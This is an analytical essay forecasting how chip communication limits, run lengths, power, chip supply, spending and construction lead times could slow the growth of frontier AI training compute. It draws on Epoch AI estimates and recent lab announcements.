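The same line puts the largest run of December 2026 at about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, roughly what all of Colossus 2 could do in 90 days. The largest public estimate for a training run is still Grok 4's, which is a tenth of that. Either companies have kept much larger runs secret or growth has already slowed. If it has slowed, communication limits are unlikely to be the cause, because they don't start to seriously reduce efficiency until around 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

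### More chips, faster chips and longer runs

Epoch AI has divided the growth since 2018 into three parts.

| Source of growth | Increase per year | Share of total growth |
|---|---|---|
| More chips per run | 1.69× | 40% |
| Longer runs | 1.53× | 33% |
| Faster chips | 1.41× | 27% |

The three rates multiply to 3.6, somewhat less than the 4.2-fold growth that the same analysis found for training compute, because many models lack data on one or more of them. Utilization contributed little, rising by a factor of about 1.1 a year among the 22 models with an estimate, but it did not fall as clusters grew. The sample is small, and none of those clusters was near the size at which the communication model predicts problems.

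Runs can't keep getting longer indefinitely, because a developer who starts later can use better algorithms and chips. Suppose these improvements together multiply what a dollar of training achieves by e^g each year. A run that must finish on a fixed date and lasts L years has to start L years earlier, so what it achieves is proportional to

L × e^(−gL)

This is largest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI estimates that each year algorithms improve threefold and chip performance per dollar grows 1.35-fold. That makes g = ln 3 + ln 1.35, or 1.4, and the best length 0.71 years, or 8.6 months, with a range of 6.1 to 14.2 months.

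Training runs have lengthened by a factor of 1.4 a year since 2020. On that trend, they will reach the limit on their length around May 2027 (confidence interval August 2025 to September 2029). Faster progress in algorithms would lower the limit. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, which would make the best length less than six months.

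Extending a training run from 90 days to nine months triples its compute, which equals about eight months of growth on the trend. But the model is also finished six months later, so the developer gains only about two months.

If training runs stop getting longer and nothing else changes, training compute will grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold. To make up the difference, developers would have to increase the number of chips per run about 3.5-fold a year, twice as fast as they have since 2018.

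A single site probably couldn't supply enough computing capacity for the largest training runs. The capacity of the largest data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. That is 3.3-fold growth a year, almost enough to sustain the trend in training compute while runs also get 1.4 times longer each year. Once runs stop getting longer, the largest ones would have to spread over more sites each year to keep up with the trend.

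### The argument for a slowdown

The case that engineering will slow the trend rests on three premises:

1. Most further growth has to come from larger clusters.
2. Larger clusters use their chips less efficiently.
3. Engineers need longer than one doubling, 5.2 months, to fix each loss of efficiency.

There is good evidence that larger clusters are needed. At their past rate of improvement, faster chips alone would take twenty years to deliver a thousandfold increase in training compute, and training runs can't get much longer. Lower-precision arithmetic can help, but each switch to a smaller number format gives only a one-time gain.

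Erdil and Schneider-Joseph warned in November 2024 that fundamental barriers could arrive in about three years. Counting from Grok 4, the trend reaches 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, their threshold for the loss of efficiency, in late 2027, almost exactly on that schedule. But their estimate was for eight-chip H100 servers. For the GB200 racks and faster network that Meta already uses, the same formula gives a threshold of 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP, which the trend wouldn't reach until the end of 2030, after a thousandfold run.

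The claim that fixes are slow is the weakest of the three. New chips and racks take years to develop, and Nvidia's larger rack has reportedly slipped to 2028. But a fix that takes two years causes no delay if engineers start two years before they need it, and the need for faster networks has been public since at least 2024. Software fixes are quicker. Nvidia raised DeepSeek-V3's training speed by 27% in three months, equal to nearly two months of growth in training compute at the trend rate.

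A more plausible cause of delay is faults that appear only after someone builds a cluster of a new size. Meta had to use real clusters to learn how long 100,000 chips take to reconnect after a failure, and nobody has yet run a single synchronized job on several million chips.

### How much time the limits would cost

A run that uses its chips half as efficiently needs twice as many of them, which costs one doubling. More generally,

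delay = 5.2 months × log₂(old utilization / new utilization)

A fall in utilization from 40% to 30% delays training runs by about two months, a fall to 20% by 5.2 months, and a fall to 10% by more than ten months. If utilization falls once and then stays level, all later runs are delayed equally, but compute still doubles every 5.2 months. The doubling time lengthens only if utilization keeps falling as clusters grow.

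Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect utilization to keep falling once bandwidth is the bottleneck, in proportion to chips^(−1/3) or chips^(−1/4). In the steeper case, doubling the number of chips multiplies the cluster's useful speed by only 2^(2/3), a 59% increase. If the number of chips keeps growing at the same rate, each doubling of compute then takes 1.5 times as long. The table shows what would happen if each condition applied for the whole thousandfold increase.

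| Condition | Doubling time | Time for a thousandfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| The trend continues | 5.2 months | 4.3 years |
| Runs stop lengthening | 6.5 months | 5.4 years |
| Utilization falls as chips^(−1/4) | 6.9 months | 5.7 years |
| Utilization falls as chips^(−1/3) | 7.8 months | 6.4 years |
| Compute per run grows only as fast as chip sales | 9 months | 7.5 years |
| Runs reach the latency limit | No further doubling | Never |

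The two utilization rows overstate the problem because they assume the decline starts immediately and the model stays the same size. Developers would use more compute to train larger models, which can use more chips efficiently. In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's formula, the number of chips a run can use efficiently grows with the square root of its compute. If we combine that with the steeper decline, the number of chips needed grows as compute^(5/4), so each doubling takes 1.25 times as long instead of 1.5.

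On H100 servers, that slower growth would apply only above 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. It would delay a run of 10²⁹ FLOP by two or three months, and one of 5 × 10²⁹ by four to six months. These estimates are based on slow growth in the critical batch size. If it grew as fast as Zhang and colleagues measured, or if the run used Meta's racks, a run a thousand times larger would stay below the threshold, and bandwidth would not delay it.

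Failures could cause a longer delay. In Google's simulation, dividing one synchronous group into 16 loosely coupled ones raised goodput from 18% to 86%. By the formula for delay, that difference amounts to almost a year. Even if loosely coupled training needed a quarter more compute to reach the same loss, the added delay would be less than two months.

Latency would stop growth rather than slow it, but the trend in training compute wouldn't reach the limit of about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP until early 2032, more than two years after a training run a thousand times larger. Longer delays or far more text per parameter would make that date earlier.

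### Chips, power, money and construction

In its 2024 study of growth to 2030, Epoch AI compared engineering limits with physical ones. It gave a range for the largest training run that each constraint would allow.

| Constraint | Largest run by 2030 |
|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| Power across American sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP |
| Chip manufacturing | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP |
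| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² FLOP |
| Latency | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² FLOP |

The study concluded that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible and that power would run short first, followed by chips. The bottlenecks for chips were advanced packaging, which joins processors to their memory, and the fast memory itself. The lower ends of the ranges for power, chips and data are at or below the size of a thousandfold run, and only the range for latency is entirely above it.

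The power estimate assumed that more efficient computing and a longer run would offset much of the growth in compute. Llama 3's training cluster needed 27 megawatts. The study projected that a 2030 run with 5,000 times the compute would need only about 200 times the power, or about 6 gigawatts, because chips would be four times as efficient, 8-bit arithmetic would double that efficiency, and the run would last three times as long. On the same assumptions, a run of 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need about 14 gigawatts.

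Chip sales are now growing more slowly than training compute has grown. The computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI. Growth appears to be slowing further, but the change isn't statistically significant and may reflect customers waiting for the next generation of chips.

A company can increase its compute faster than the world's supply grows for a while by taking a larger share. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-equipped developers together used less than half. OpenAI's capacity roughly quadrupled each year, from about 100,000 H100-equivalents in 2023 to 1.7 million in 2025. But a company with an eighth of the world's chips can double its share only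 three times. If OpenAI and Anthropic started with a combined 20% and quadrupled their compute each year while the world's tripled, they would have about 80% within five years.

After that, training compute could keep growing at the old pace only if the whole industry built faster. Spending on AI chips and data centers is approaching $1 trillion a year, or almost 1% of the world economy. Epoch AI calculates that fourfold growth in compute would then require spending to more than double every year, which it considers possible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

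A single run would be expensive but might be affordable. The cost of the largest runs has risen about 3.5-fold a year. If that continued for 4.3 years from Grok 4's estimated $490 million, a run a thousand times larger would cost a little over $100 billion. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure from July to September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Its spending has been quadrupling each year, though most of that money doesn't go to one training run.

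Building a gigawatt data center takes about two years, long enough for training compute to double nearly five times. A company can sustain that growth despite the wait by starting ever larger sites before the earlier ones are finished, but growth slows when the wait gets longer. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that the wait gets longer as budgets rise. Buying up to $1 billion of chips takes about half a year, and a $3 billion data center takes one to two years. At $300 billion, the industry would need new chip factories, which take four to five years to build.

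By that account, each tenfold increase in a company's total compute adds about a year to the wait. If the same rule applied to training runs, a tenfold increase would take 2.4 years instead of 1.4, and a thousandfold increase about 7.3 years. Epoch AI thinks the added wait for each tenfold increase could be as short as four months, in which case a thousandfold increase would take 5.3 years. Some projects also move far faster than usual, such as xAI's first Colossus data center, which was built in 122 days.

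Even if utilization fell at the steeper rate throughout, communication limits would delay a thousandfold run less than limiting the growth of training compute to the pace of chip sales would. The two problems can also compound, because low utilization further reduces the compute available to a company that is already short of chips.

### Smaller runs by choice

Most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, while Colossus 2 could do fifty times as much in 90 days. On the trend, training compute takes more than two years to grow that much. If the difficulty of coordinating chips were holding developers back, their best models should have used nearly as much compute as the largest run a site could support. Instead, developers spread their chips across several models, experiments and serving users.

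Better algorithms are one reason they can do so. Epoch AI's earlier analysis attributed about two thirds of the improvement in language models over the previous decade to larger scale. Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. The two statements cover different periods, so both may be right.

Reinforcement learning is another reason. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score, and the highest score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Models trained without reinforcement learning improved by only 6 points a year. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the acceleration to April 2024, a few months before the first reasoning models, so reinforcement learning may not explain all of the acceleration.

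These methods still need compute. Pretraining once accounted for 90% to 99% of a model's training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, but later stages can now use a significant amount too. Much of that later work is generating answers, which can run over slow networks and across distant sites. Total training compute could therefore keep doubling even if pretraining runs became hard to enlarge. Finding better algorithms also takes experiments, and Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

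### Engineering done by AI

AI could shorten the time engineers need to write faster communication software, find faulty chips or choose a layout. OpenAI's researchers have recently doubled their use of coding agents about every month, measured at list prices, but this figure doesn't measure how much faster their work goes.

The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI speeds up research inside the company. Anthropic kept most of the evidence that METR found most informative out of the public report, saying it could help other developers move faster. Researchers at both METR and Anthropic were also unsure how to interpret much of what METR saw.

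Even a large speedup would ease some limits much more than others. Software to recover from failures can improve in weeks, but power stations and chip factories depend on permits, equipment and construction crews. Epoch AI describes using robots or AI planning to build them faster as very speculative.

### Deliberate delays

Anthropic has postponed a pretraining run for reasons unrelated to hardware. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), its chief executive, Amodei, said the company had delayed its next model's pretraining by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He said no safety or security incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic would extend it if necessary, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay,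 calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

A six-week delay sets training compute back by about a quarter of a doubling, as much as a fall in utilization from 40% to 33% would. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished one round of pretraining and would have spent the time on later training stages anyway, but outsiders can't tell. The trend also tracks the largest training run at any company, so a delay at one developer doesn't necessarily affect it.

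A shared limit would matter more, because it could hold back large pretraining runs however good the hardware became. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that developers adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and not cross them until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan supports working on shared measures but objects that pretraining loss leaves out everything a model learns from reinforcement learning. Companies could therefore put more compute into reinforcement learning while staying within the limit.

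### How earlier forecasts fared

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology forecast in 2022 that growth in computing power would slow and that researchers would turn to more specialized methods. Growth did fall well below the 3.4-month doubling that OpenAI had reported. But companies kept relying on more compute, and the largest training runs have grown about 10,000-fold since 2020.

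In its 2024 study, Epoch AI assumed that training compute would grow fourfold a year toward 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030. On that path, the largest training run at the end of 2026 should be about 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Grok 4 was well above the path when it was released and is now slightly below it, so the forecast is still roughly on course.

Evidence from the first year since the September 2025 warning about lead times is mixed. The starting point was 2.2-fold annual growth in OpenAI's spending on compute, but the company has since planned to triple its spending in 2026, to $50 billion. Investment sped up, contrary to the prediction of more caution. On the other hand, training runs were forecast to grow fivefold a year for another one or two years, but no public estimate has yet shown a run larger than Grok 4. The main prediction, that a trillion-dollar cluster will arrive around 2035 instead of 2030,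 can't be tested yet.

*Slowdown After 2028*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, forecasts that growth in pretraining compute will slow after about 2029 because funding will no longer keep up. Repeating this decade's growth would then take until about 2050. The forecast assumes that AI will not have become a transformative commercial success by 2029. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026.
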